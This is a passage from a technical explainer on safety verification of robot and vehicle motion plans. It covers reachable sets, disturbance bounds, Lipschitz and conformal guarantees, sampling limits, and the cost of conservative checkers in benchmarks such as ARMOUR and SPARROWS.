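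Parts also change after W is fitted. When the researchers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the old reachable sets did not contain the next run between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after its start. They refitted W to contain that run and at least 99% of the old set in every direction, which raised the bound on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73. If no measurements of the changed system exist, they suggest enlarging W by a margin based on engineering judgement, which carries no statistical guarantee.

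## Can measurements alone justify the bound?

Suppose the cart's error depends only on where a move starts, because the floor is uneven. Engineers measure one move from 0 m and one from 1 m, and find no error in either. A plan also includes a move from 2 m. The two measurements don't limit the error there, because a ramp at 2 m would not have changed either of them.

Huang and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem. In their setting, the checker has a nominal model and a finite number of one-step measurements from the real system, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It must either return a reachable tube or decline. Once a plan enters a region without measurements, no deterministic checker can combine these three properties:

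- The tube contains the trajectory of every system that fits the measurements.
- The tube has a finite width.
- The model's error is unrestricted away from the measured points.

They call this a trilemma.

### Two carts that fit the same data

The proof constructs two systems with identical measurements. In the cart example, φ(x) is a smooth bump that equals 1 at x = 2 m and 0 everywhere more than half a metre from that point. Carts A and B have errors aφ(x) and −aφ(x), where a is any positive number. Both errors are zero at 0 m and 1 m, so both carts fit the data.

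Suppose both carts start at 0 m and follow a plan of 1 m moves. They travel together until they reach 2 m, and the next move takes cart A to 3 + a and cart B to 3 − a. The checker has the same model, data and plan in both cases, so it must return the same answer. Any tube it returns that is valid for both carts must be at least 2a wide at this step. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite width is enough.

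The argument works in any number of dimensions and with noisy measurements. It applies only if the data have a gap around one state and action that the plan passes through, and the plan does not return to exactly that state and action later.

A checker that uses an error bound of 0.1 m everywhere resolves the trilemma by giving up the third property, because its disturbance set W is an assumption wherever nobody has measured the error.

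### Smoothness makes the width finite

Limits on the size, slope and curvature of the model's error also limit the height of the bump. If the gap in the data has radius h, the slope limit allows a height proportional to h, and the curvature limit allows one proportional to h². Measuring closer to the plan therefore reduces the bump's maximum height, but that maximum stays above zero as long as there is a gap.

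For this case, Huang and colleagues prove that the tube's half-width at the end of the plan is at least

a ‖PGe‖ − Ca².

Here a is the height of the bump, e is the direction in which it pushes the state, and G describes how the remaining steps stretch or shrink a small difference. P picks out the coordinates that matter for safety, such as position, and C accounts for nonlinearity. For the open-loop cart, later moves leave the gap between the two carts unchanged, so the half-width is at least a.

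In a simulated car with six state variables, the researchers placed bumps at different steps and in different coordinates. All 64 admissible combinations gave a positive lower bound, the largest about 0.04. No sound checker can return a narrower tube for that plan, however it uses the data.

### ForeReach and the slope limit

ForeReach, the checker that Huang and colleagues propose, requires a limit on how fast the model's error can change from one state and action to another. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz bound. With one variable and a slope limit L, it requires

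|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for all x and y, where r is the model's error. Each measurement then restricts the error everywhere else. If the measured error at xᵢ is rᵢ and the measurement is off by at most s, the error at x lies between

rᵢ − s − L |x − xᵢ| and rᵢ + s + L |x − xᵢ|.

The checker computes this interval for every measurement and takes the intersection. The result is a set-membership bound, because it describes the set of all errors consistent with the data and the limit.

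Suppose the cart's measurements are exact and L is 0.2. At 0.5 m, both measurements are half a metre away, so the error is between −0.1 and 0.1 m. At 2 m, the measurement at 0 m allows ±0.4 m and the one at 1 m allows ±0.2 m, so the error is between −0.2 and 0.2 m.

When the position is uncertain, the checker has to use the largest error possible anywhere in the reachable set. If the cart starts at exactly 2 m and moves 1 m, it ends up in [2.8, 3.2]. The far end is 2.2 m from the nearest measurement, so the next 1 m move may be off by up to 0.44 m, and the cart ends up in [3.36, 4.64]. One more measurement, showing zero error at 3 m, would reduce the 0.44 m to 0.04 m and the interval to [3.76, 4.24], but more measurements near 0 m would change neither.

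The slope limit applies to the nominal model's error, not to the system's full dynamics, so a good nominal model allows a much smaller limit. In the car benchmark, the slopes of the full dynamics were about 11 times as large as those of the error.

### Why data can refute the limit but never establish it

Two measurements contradict the slope limit if their errors differ by more than L times the distance between them, plus 2s for measurement noise. An error of 0.15 m at 0.5 m would contradict the cart's limit of 0.2, which allows the error to change by only 0.1 m over that distance. ForeReach tests every pair of measurements and certifies nothing if any pair fails.

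Passing the test doesn't prove the limit. The cart's error could rise from zero at 1.4 m to 0.5 m at 1.5 m, then fall back to zero at 1.6 m. That slope is 25 times the limit, but measurements at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m would all show zero error. Extra measurements would narrow the gaps, but they could still miss a steeper bump between two measured points.

Estimating the limit from the data fails for the same reason. Huang and colleagues tried three published slope estimators on a system whose error is constant across the measured speeds but rises at higher speeds, and all three estimators returned zero.

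The limit therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as equations of motion with known ranges for their parameters. In one test, the researchers assumed they knew the formula for the missing effect but knew its parameters only within a range. ForeReach certified 99.3% of the safe plans in a region with measurements when the range was ±5%, and 87.0% when it was ±20%. It issued no false certificates for plans outside that region.

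### Two benchmarks, and what happens when the limit is wrong

The main experiments used two simulated systems, a point mass with four state variables and the car with six. "Supported" plans stayed in a region where measurements had been taken, while "unsupported" plans left it. For the car, the measurements included hard turns to one side, and the unsupported plans turned hard to the other side.

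In the point-mass test, a baseline fitted one error bound to 100 measurements and used it everywhere. It certified all the unsupported plans, but none of the true trajectories stayed inside its tubes, and half of the certified plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of the unsupported plans and 99.8% of the safe supported ones.

The table shows the results for the car with 400 measurements.

| Method | Unsupported trajectories contained | Safe supported plans certified |
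|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% of completed tubes | 98.3% |
| One fitted bound used everywhere | 4.5% | 98.0% |
| One fitted bound per region | 90.2% | 7.0% |
| Gaussian process, three standard deviations | 10.2% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz method | 100% | 0% |

ForeReach completed a tube for only 5.3% of the unsupported plans. The rest left the region where the slope limit was supposed to hold, so ForeReach declined them. With 25 measurements, the single fitted bound had contained 42% of the unsupported trajectories. The additional measurements came from the supported region and narrowed the tube without adding information about the unsupported region.

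The researchers also tested ForeReach on short action sequences produced by a neural network. It declined 5.1% of plans in the quarter closest to the measurements and 95.9% of those in the farthest quarter. With 400 measurements on a fixed grid, it certified 69.5% of the safe plans. Moving the measurements to the regions the network's plans visit raised this to 97.1%.

These results depend on correct slope limits, which the researchers could derive because they had written the simulated systems. They also tested a wrong limit on a system whose steepest slope was 31.7 times that limit. The measurements didn't contradict it, so ForeReach computed a tube that was too narrow and certified a plan that hit the obstacle. With noisy measurements, the wrong limit passed again, but the noise widened the tube enough to reach the obstacle, so ForeReach did not certify the plan. Even after the researchers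 halved the wrong limit, the pairwise test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

### The case for a probabilistic bound

A checker does not need a slope limit if its bound only has to contain the next run with high probability. Repeated runs of the real system are direct evidence of that probability. The standard tool is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one without assuming any particular distribution.

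Suppose engineers run the cart's five-step plan 99 times. For each run, they divide the cart's deviation from its planned position at each step k by k, and record the largest result as the run's score. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest, say 0.08 m. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 0.08 m. If the score is within that limit, the cart stays within 0.08k metres of its planned position at every step k and stops no farther than 5.40 m, short of the wall at 5.8 m.

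With n runs and a permitted failure rate α, the rule sets the bound to the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this rank exceeds n, the bound is infinite, so a 99.99% guarantee needs at least 9,999 runs. The bound can exclude the largest errors, unlike ConfID's coverage bound, which comes from a model that contains every recorded run.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 runs, the actual coverage falls below 95% for 43.6% of such sets. Taking the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest reduces this to 3.7%. Achieving 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs.

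Using one score per run also reduces the number of runs needed to check long plans. A checker that bounded each step separately would have to add up the failure probabilities. For 95% over 50 steps, each step would need 99.9%, which takes at least 999 runs. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that such sums can be overly conservative. They use a single score for the whole trajectory and weight each step's error to make the bound as tight as possible.

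Conformal bounds can also handle noise that no finite W contains, such as Gaussian noise. CDDR, the method in the paper on conformalized reachability, fits a linear model and adds a calibrated error box to its predicted sets. The researchers compared it with a method that is given the true noise bound and encloses every linear model consistent with the data. That method's sets were on average 2.6 times as large by volume as CDDR's for one type of bounded noise and 47 million times as large for another. However, they provide a stronger guarantee, because they cover every noise sequence within the bound, while CDDR aims to cover 95% of trajectories.

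Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, calibrate across whole planning problems with different obstacles, starts and goals. They enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by the conformal bound, and any planner can then solve the tighter problem. In a simulated quadrotor test with a learned nominal model and random disturbances, every plan returned at the 90% level reached its goal without a collision. Planning with the nominal model alone succeeded in about 55% of the same problems. The 90% level applies to problems drawn at random, so plans for one kind of problem may fail much more often.

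Another probabilistic guarantee uses an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions. The plan must be safe with the required probability under all of them. If an error is known only to have mean zero and standard deviation σ, keeping the chance of overshooting below 5% for every such distribution requires a margin of about 4.4σ, compared with 1.6σ for a normal distribution. The guarantee still depends on the containment assumption, in this case that the set contains the true distribution. Natraj and colleagues add that planners of this kind still rely on a known stochastic model or model class.

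### When conditions change

Conformal prediction requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. If the ninety-nine calibration runs were on a dry floor and the new run is on a wet floor, the runs are not exchangeable and the ranking argument fails.

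In their experiments with CDDR, Huang and colleagues changed the starting states and the controller after calibration. The table shows how many test trajectories stayed inside the sets at every step, against a target of 95%.

| Test conditions | CDDR | State calibration, with model | State calibration, without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners of the starting set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
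| Feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start with a constant extreme input | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The two alternatives calibrate on where the states end up, which changes with the starts and inputs. CDDR calibrates on the difference between the real trajectory and the model's prediction for the same start and inputs. If the linear model is accurate, almost all of this difference is noise, which stayed the same in these tests. However, CDDR's final set was about six times as large.

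If the model is inaccurate, its error also varies with the start and the inputs. The paper shows that raising the threshold by 2ρ makes CDDR's guarantee hold for every controller, where ρ bounds the effect of the model's error over all permitted starts and inputs. It leaves finding ρ from data to future work. For a nonlinear system with gaps in its data, the trilemma implies that finding ρ would require a further assumption.

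Weighting the calibration data can correct for changed conditions if the weights are known. Huang and colleagues applied the equations of one such method, by Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, to their fixed car plans. The bound was infinite with up to 100 measurements and finite with 200 or 400, but in the finite cases the permitted failure probability added up to about 30, and any value above 1 is meaningless. The original method was designed for a feedback controller, and they replaced some of its components, so this result applies only to their adaptation.

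### A planner that searches for accepted plans

A planner can break exchangeability even if the floor, the cart and the noise stay the same, because it does not choose plans at random. Suppose 5% of candidate plans have errors above the bound, and these plans also look fastest because the nominal model ignores tyre slip. If all candidates pass the check, then 99.4% of the time a planner that picks whichever of 100 independent candidates looks fastest will choose one whose error exceeds the bound, even though the bound holds for 95% of candidates.

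The risk seems greater when the estimated error varies from place to place, because the planner then tends to favor regions where the estimate is small, including regions where it is too small. A worst-case bound that holds for every plan doesn't have this problem, however extensively the planner searches.

The experiments with CDDR and ForeReach give indirect evidence. One method's coverage fell to 11.3% on extreme inputs, and a single fitted bound, applied everywhere, certified unsafe plans outside the data as safe. However, the researchers constructed these tests, so the results show how badly a bound can fail on unusual plans but not how often a planner would find such plans.

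Natraj and colleagues address the problem by defining each calibration score as the largest error over all plans that solve the problem in the nominal model, so the bound covers whichever plan the planner picks. Computing this maximum is usually impossible, so they approximated it with ten plans per problem. Coverage stayed above the target in all their tests. This is mildly reassuring because the planner searched for plans that met the tightened constraints. But it generated plans by random search, as in calibration, and did not optimise them for speed or any other quantity that might favour large errors.

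Calibrating on the planner's own output would help only while the planner keeps choosing similar plans. A new bound changes which plans pass, which changes the distribution of plans again.

### Why covering most of the probability is not enough

Suppose one cart in 50 leaves the factory with a wheel so large that the cart hits the wall every time it runs the five-step plan. A set that contains 95% of the fleet's runs can leave out every run of these carts. The statistical guarantee is correct, but it does not protect the owner of such a cart.

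Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to locate the whole reachable set rather than only the part that holds most of the probability. An estimate may miss a thin or rarely visited region that contains almost no probability but lies far from everything else. They rule out such cases by assuming that the starting set has no thin spikes, that the samples cover all of it with at least a minimum density, and that the speeds of two nearby states differ by at most L times the distance between them.

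Even then, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables n. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, T the time horizon and r the required accuracy. For small enough r, any method based on fewer than

(e^(LT) R / r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

independent samples misses the required accuracy with a probability above δ on at least one system that meets the conditions.

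With R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 210 samples for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 250 billion for ten. By contrast, 59 runs are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence in any number of dimensions. The formula describes the worst case and applies to methods that use only the end points of sampled trajectories. Interval and zonotope methods avoid this sample requirement by using the model's equations, but for a real system those equations need their own justification.

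Liu and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms with two to four joints. Their fitted curves imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the starting states adaptively to find extreme outcomes reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but the factor still grows with each added joint. Their analysis covers only systems without freely chosen inputs. A disturbance that may take a new value at every step adds more possibilities to sample. The limit L is another bound that samples can refute but not establish.

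## What does the caution cost, and how can the cost be cut?

When a checker refuses safe plans, a robot takes a longer route, drives more slowly or stops with its task unfinished. Whether engineers can avoid this depends on why the checker's set is larger than what can really happen. Suppose the cart's plan has twenty moves of 1 m, each with an assumed error of up to 0.1 m. Leaving aside the uncertain start, the checker's interval after the last move extends 2.0 m to either side of the planned position. Four things can make such an interval too wide:

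- The disturbance set may be wider than reality. If the worst error is really 0.08 m, rounding it up to 0.1 m accounts for 0.4 m of the 2.0 m.
- The computation may be loose. An algorithm that adds 1 cm per step, for instance through the wrapping effect, widens the interval to 2.2 m.
- The model may let the worst case recur at every step. If the cart's wheel is off-centre, a move that goes 0.08 m too far may always precede one that falls 0.08 m short. The cart then never strays more than 0.08 m, but W permits twenty errors in the same direction.
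- The check may ignore feedback. If a controller halves the deviation in each step before the new error arrives, the cart never strays more than 0.2 m.

The benefit of each change depends on the others. When the check includes feedback, correcting the error bound to 0.08 m saves 0.04 m instead of 0.4 m, and the loose algorithm adds 0.02 m instead of 0.2 m. So it usually makes sense to include the controller before refining anything else.

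### Measuring the cost

Engineers can separate these causes by changing one part of the check at a time. They can refit W to recorded runs, switch to a tighter algorithm, replay recorded error sequences through the model, or run the check with and without the controller.

The size of the reachable set is easy to compare but can be misleading. A set that is 10% wider along each of 12 axes has about three times the volume, yet on an empty floor even a huge set won't make the checker reject a safe plan. The false rejection rate, which is the share of safe plans that the checker rejects, is a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing which plans are safe.

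It is hard to establish whether a safe plan exists. In *Safe Planning for Articulated Robots Using Reachability-based Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, Michaux, Li and colleagues (2024) placed obstacles at random around a robot arm and noted that some tasks might have no solution, so a failed task does not necessarily mean that the planner rejected a safe plan.

Simulating a rejected plan may not show whether the rejection was correct. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) describes a simulated drone whose computed reachable set touched an obstacle. In a million random simulations of the flight, the drone hit the obstacle seven times. The rejection was correct, but an experimenter who ran only 1,000 simulations would have had a 99% chance of seeing no collision and counting the rejection as a false alarm.

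A robot's user cares most about task success, speed and the distance the robot keeps from obstacles. These also depend on the planner and the computer, so the checker may not be the cause of a poor result.

### Wheeled robots that can always stop

FaSTrack's tracking-error bound holds however the planner moves. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018) object in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* that this bounds the error for too many trajectories. Computing reachable sets for only a few manoeuvres chosen in advance has the opposite drawback, because the situation may call for a different one.

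Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD) covers a continuous family of trajectories described by a few parameters. Before the journey, it bounds how far the robot can stray from any trajectory in the family. During the journey, the robot rules out parameter values that could lead to a collision with the obstacles in view, and chooses among the rest. Every plan includes a fail-safe manoeuvre, which the robot carries out if it finds no new plan in time.

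Kousik and colleagues compared RTD in simulation with a sampling-based planner and nonlinear model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of actions. They also ran it on a Segway at up to 1.25 m/s and a car-like rover at 1.5 m/s, among randomly placed stationary boxes. They report that RTD stayed safe, and always had a new plan or a stop available, in thousands of simulations and dozens of hardware runs.

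Checking plans against a bounded disturbance set may stop a robot short of its goal. But the alternatives also need margins, because planners that simplify the robot's motion to save time have to enlarge the obstacles to compensate.

### Robot arms among boxes

*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to robot arms in a planner called ARMTD. *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARMOUR, which allows for uncertain masses. The paper tested ARMOUR on 100 simulated tasks in which a seven-joint arm had to reach a goal among 13 to 40 boxes. Each link's mass could differ from its nominal value by up to 3%.

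ARMOUR reached the goal in 92 of 100 tasks and stopped safely in the other eight. ARMTD reached 72 goals, also without a crash. CHOMP, a planner that discourages collisions but does not rule them out, reached 87 and crashed 13 times. ARMTD and CHOMP were given the true masses, while ARMOUR was not.

ARMOUR allowed for more uncertainty than ARMTD and still completed 20 more tasks. Its developers think this is probably because its sets fit the arm more tightly. The result suggests that loose computation prevented more tasks from being completed than the uncertain masses did. The test can't confirm this, because the two planners differ in other ways and ARMOUR wasn't also run with known masses. Even with its guarantee, ARMOUR completed at least as many tasks as CHOMP. A separate collision check would have stopped CHOMP's 13 crashes, but CHOMP would still have completed only 87 tasks.

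On seven harder tasks, ARMOUR reached no goals when a simple planner gave it waypoints along a straight line, but six when a sampling-based planner chose the waypoints. The safety check was the same both times, so the seven safe stops in the first test are weak evidence of how conservative the check is.

The 2024 paper tested SPARROWS, a planner that encloses the moving arm in overlapping spheres. The researchers ran 100 tasks for each number of boxes and gave SPARROWS and ARMTD half a second for each plan. The table shows how many tasks each planner completed, with collisions in brackets.

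| Planner | 10 boxes | 20 boxes | 40 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARROWS, up to 30°/s² | 87 | 62 | 40 |
| SPARROWS, up to 7.5°/s² | 79 | 61 | 34 |
| ARMTD, up to 7.5°/s² | 79 | 50 | 2 |
| MPOT | 57 (43) | 22 (78) | 9 (91) |
| ARMTD, up to 30°/s² | 56 | 17 | 0 |
| TrajOpt | 33 (67) | 9 (91) | 6 (94) |
| CHOMP | 30 | 9 | 4 |

With ten boxes and a low acceleration limit, the two set-based planners did equally well. Raising the limit helped SPARROWS but hurt ARMTD, whose sets became too large to fit through narrow gaps. SPARROWS completed 87 tasks at the higher limit, so at least 87 were solvable, and ARMTD failed at least 31 of those. ARMTD needed only 0.24 seconds per plan on average, so its failures were probably due mainly to loose sets rather than slow planning.

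With 40 boxes, its average time rose to 0.51 seconds, just over the limit, so slow computation was also a cause. Nobody knows how many of the 60 tasks that SPARROWS failed at the higher limit had a solution.

The unsafe optimisers TrajOpt and MPOT completed fewer of these tasks than SPARROWS. On 14 harder tasks, MPOT completed six and crashed in the other eight, while SPARROWS completed five at the higher acceleration limit and never crashed. *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024) later used a neural network to predict the spheres, which makes the guarantee only probabilistic.

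### Better networks can get worse verdicts

Generative motion planners are neural networks that learn from examples to propose whole trajectories. Nath and colleagues found that larger networks followed the expert examples more closely and had smaller true reachable sets. But their computed sets were larger, because the verification software bounds a large network less tightly than a small one. For one planner with 756 neurons, the computed set grew without limit although the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

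Improving a network in this way makes the robot safer but also makes the checker more likely to reject the robot's plans. Nath and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the large network out of the check. The large network produces a fixed reference trajectory, and a much smaller network, typically with two layers of eight neurons, steers the robot along it. The checker only has to analyse the small network and the robot's motion.

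The researchers tested this on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model, a type of generative planner, 78.5% were safe when the drone followed them without correction, and 94.4% were safe with the small controller. The researchers then kept only the plans whose computed sets avoided the obstacle and reached the goal, so every remaining plan was safe for all the permitted starting states and disturbances. These percentages show the gain in safety, but not how many safe plans the check may have discarded.

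### The robot that finds no acceptable path

A checker can leave a robot with no acceptable plan. Suppose people stand evenly spaced on a floor, one per 10 m², and each may walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After two seconds, each person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 3 m around their starting point, and these circles cover the whole floor. The checker has to reject every two-second plan, even standing still, because someone could walk into the robot.

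Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that predicting each person's movements more accurately would not solve it. In a dense crowd, a gap often opens only because people make room for whoever is approaching, so a planner that ignores this response finds no way through. They proposed predicting the movements of the people and the robot together, assuming that all of them try to avoid collisions.

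For a worst-case checker, such cooperation would be a further containment assumption. It excludes many behaviours from the model, such as a person looking at a phone and not stepping aside. If people usually cooperate but sometimes don't, a probabilistic guarantee is more suitable than a bounded set.

Another response keeps the worst-case circles but changes the unsafe set so that the robot must never drive into anyone, but someone may walk into it after it has stopped. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s², it needs one second and half a metre to stop from 1 m/s. A person could cover 1.5 m in that time, so the robot needs 2 m of free space. At 0.5 m/s, it needs only about 0.9 m. The robot can keep moving through a fairly dense crowd by slowing down, but it still has to stop when people come closer than that.

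Stopping is a good fallback for a robot arm among fixed boxes. In a demonstration by Michaux and colleagues, the planner ARMTD stopped the arm safely but got stuck short of the goal, while the planners MPOT and TrajOpt hit obstacles. A stuck arm can be left safely until someone helps, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger.

### Disturbance sets that depend on the state

A single error bound has to cover the worst conditions anywhere, even for moves that never meet them. The oily patch between 2.2 and 2.8 m can make the cart slide up to 0.25 m too far. If the 0.25 m bound applies to all five moves, the cart could get as far as 6.30 m, past the wall at 5.8 m, so the plan fails. The plan passes if the bound applies only to the move that crosses the patch, because the cart then reaches 5.30 m at most.

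Caution can be reduced in a similar way for real vehicles. In *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, Schürmann, Heß and colleagues compared a simple car model with a detailed one that has 29 state variables. The steering error needed to make the two models agree grew with speed, but the researchers used the largest bound, 0.5°, for every manoeuvre. A bound that depended on speed would give smaller sets for slower manoeuvres.

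However, each local bound needs its own justification. Their five test drives with a real car were all lane changes at 10 m/s, so they alone could not support a separate bound for 25 m/s. Dividing the measurements among regions can also make the checker too cautious. In the car benchmark of Huang and colleagues, fitting one bound per region led the checker to certify only 7% of the safe plans.

The checker also needs precise information about where each bound applies. Suppose engineers know only that the oily patch lies between 1.9 and 3.1 m. Three of the five moves touch that stretch, and adding 0.25 m for each means the cart could reach 5.80 m. There it would touch the wall, so the checker rejects the plan again.

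### Splitting

Splitting the reachable set helps in this case. After three moves, the cart is between 2.95 and 3.55 m, and the stretch that may be oily ends at 3.1 m. If the checker splits the interval there, it has to allow for a slide in the fourth move only for the lower part. The farthest possible final position is then 5.55 m, and the plan passes without any new assumption.

Splitting helps when the disturbance set varies across the reachable set or when the model is nonlinear. For a linear model with a fixed disturbance set W, it doesn't improve on an exact computation, because the pieces together reach the same states.

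Caution requires extra computation. For a drone that moves in a plane, Nath and colleagues split the starting set into four pieces, and each computation took about two minutes. For a drone with 12 state variables, four pieces took 36 minutes for a five-second flight, so such a check has to happen in advance. Once the computed sets for the planar drone were stored, testing them against a new arrangement of obstacles took about 0.12 seconds.

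They also gave each piece of a large starting set its own reference trajectory. When a single controller had to steer the whole starting set towards one reference, the computed set grew out of bounds.

### Feedback tubes

A feedback tube is the reachable set around a reference trajectory when a controller keeps correcting deviations. Its width depends on the controller, so engineers can choose the controller that makes it narrowest. Schürmann and colleagues do this for two-second car manoeuvres, using an optimiser that adjusts the controller to minimise the final reachable set under disturbances and sensor errors.

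They also require the final set to fit inside the starting set of the next manoeuvre. Each starting set allows an error of 0.2 m in either position coordinate, 1.15° in heading and 0.2 m/s in speed. Since every manoeuvre in their example ends within these limits, the car can perform them in any order, and the uncertainty does not build up from one to the next. The drawback is that the car has to follow the stored manoeuvres closest to its intended path.

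Feedback also uses some of the system's control capacity. If disturbances can push the cart 0.1 m off course in every step, the motor must keep 0.1 m of movement per step in reserve to correct for them. A motor that can move the cart 1 m per step therefore allows planned moves of only 0.9 m, so a 9 m journey takes ten steps instead of nine. Stronger feedback narrows the tube but does not reduce this reserve.

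ARMOUR has the same trade-off. Its controller keeps each joint within about 0.7° of the plan, or 1.3 cm at a distance of 1 m. Greater uncertainty about the masses doesn't widen this bound, but the controller may need more torque to stay within it. The planner has to discard any motion that might exceed the motors' limits.

The proof of ARMOUR's guarantee also assumes continuous correction, but a real controller holds each command until its next update, typically for a millisecond or less. Michaux and colleagues note that the proof would need an extension to cover this.

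Some plans also use feedback to decide what to do next. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) compares six planners for a seven-joint arm. Three could change course when the arm touched something, while their counterparts had to commit to one sequence of motions. At the highest level of motion uncertainty, only the planners that used contact found any solution within 50 minutes, and some of those solutions were partial. When a plan branches on feedback, the checker has to examine every branch, and a robot that relies on contact has to touch its surroundings without causing damage.

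### Shorter plans, made more often

Frequent replanning limits how long errors can accumulate. Without feedback, a starting error of 0.05 m and an error of up to 0.1 m per move can put the cart 2.05 m off course after twenty moves. If the cart measures its position to within 0.05 m after every five moves and replans from there, it never deviates from its current plan by more than 0.55 m.

A short plan can end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so each plan needs to end with a fallback. ARMOUR's plans last one second, and the second half is the fallback, which the arm carries out only if no new plan is ready by the end of the first half.

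This limits the time available to compute each plan. ARMOUR averaged 0.36 seconds per plan, with half a second available. The robot also has to see far enough ahead, so RTD prescribes a minimum sensor range. The Segway in the RTD experiments replanned every half second and could travel about 0.63 m in that time, so it needed at least that much clear space plus room to stop.

A robot that plans only a second ahead can also enter a dead end, as ARMOUR's results with straight-line waypoints suggest. A longer-range planner can help the robot avoid dead ends. The planner's route does not need a safety proof because the checker examines every short plan.

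### Narrowing the set during operation

Some unknown quantities stay constant, and a checker that lets them vary between moves is too cautious. Suppose the cart's wheel may be up to 2% too large or too small, and the plan is ten 1 m moves out and ten back. The errors cancel for any wheel size, so the cart returns to its starting point. A checker that allows a new error of up to 0.02 m in every move calculates that the cart could end up to 0.4 m from that point.

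A constant error can also be measured during operation. If position readings are accurate to 0.5 cm, a 10 m drive determines the wheel's error to within 0.1%. Over another 20 m in the same direction, the wheel then adds 2 cm of uncertainty instead of 40 cm. The computation is easy because each measurement rules out some possible wheel sizes.

Narrowing the bound this way relies on the wheel's size staying the same. In the basic world model, each disturbance can take any value in W regardless of earlier ones, so even a thousand small errors don't justify a smaller bound on the next. Schürmann and colleagues set their bounds before deployment and don't adapt them during driving. Narrowing seems reasonable for the mass of an object in a robot's grip, which normally stays the same throughout a lift. It is much riskier for the friction of a floor, because the next few metres may be wet.

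## How is a checker built and run so that its own errors and broken bounds are caught?

A checker that runs during operation may finish too late, rely on a disturbance bound that no longer holds, or contain a programming error. Lateness is the easiest to handle. The checker examines every plan together with a fallback, and the system carries out the fallback unless the checker approves a new plan in time.

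The car from the Hamilton-Jacobi example drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², but a slope may push it forward with up to 1 m/s². Each plan is to coast for half a second and then brake to a stop. In the worst case, the car covers 5.1 m while coasting, reaches 10.5 m/s and needs another 13.8 m to stop, so the checker accepts the plan if the gap is more than 18.9 m. The gap is 20 m, so it accepts. The next plan would begin at a gap of about 15 m, and the checker rejects it while the car is still coasting. The car therefore brakes as the accepted plan prescribes and stops at least 1.1 m from the wall.

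### Why the cycle keeps the system safe

An accepted plan has a driving part and a fallback. Both must avoid the unsafe set for every disturbance in W, and the fallback must end in a condition that stays safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, sketch a proof by induction that a vehicle following this rule stays safe:

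- At the start, the vehicle stands still in a safe place. Staying there counts as an accepted plan.
- Suppose the vehicle is executing an accepted plan. If the checker approves a new plan before the point where the two separate, the vehicle switches to it. If the checker rejects the new plan, finishes late or receives no plan at all, the vehicle continues with the old plan and its fallback. Both options are safe.

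The proof depends on the containment assumption holding in every cycle. The check of a new plan must also start from every state the vehicle might be in when it switches to that plan, because the planned state is only one of them.

Not every standstill is a safe ending. Althoff and Dolan, in *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models for the Safety Verification*, rule out stopping in a lane with oncoming traffic or on a railway crossing. Pek and Althoff also let a fallback end while the car is still moving, provided that it keeps a distance of

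v² / 2a − v_b² / 2a_b + vδ

from the vehicle ahead. Here v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration and δ its reaction time, while v_b and a_b are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The formula holds if that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car. With values from their experiments (both vehicles at 13.9 m/s, decelerations of 4 and 5 m/s², and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds), the distance is 9.0 m. A car at that distance can always avoid a rear-end collision by braking, so a check over a few seconds gives a guarantee without a time limit.

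### Fitting the check into the time available

The checker must receive a new plan early enough to finish checking it before the vehicle reaches the point where the new plan leaves the old one. In Althoff and Dolan's Cadillac tests, checking a 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop, so a new manoeuvre of that length has to branch off at least 4.2 seconds ahead of the car's present position. The planner can calculate this lead time in advance because checking time is proportional to the length of the manoeuvre.

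Althoff and Dolan's program, like JuliaReach, guesses a bound on the linearisation error and then tests it. If the guess is too small, the program rejects the plan instead of trying again, because nobody could predict how long repeated attempts would take. It therefore rejects some plans that it would have accepted after another attempt.

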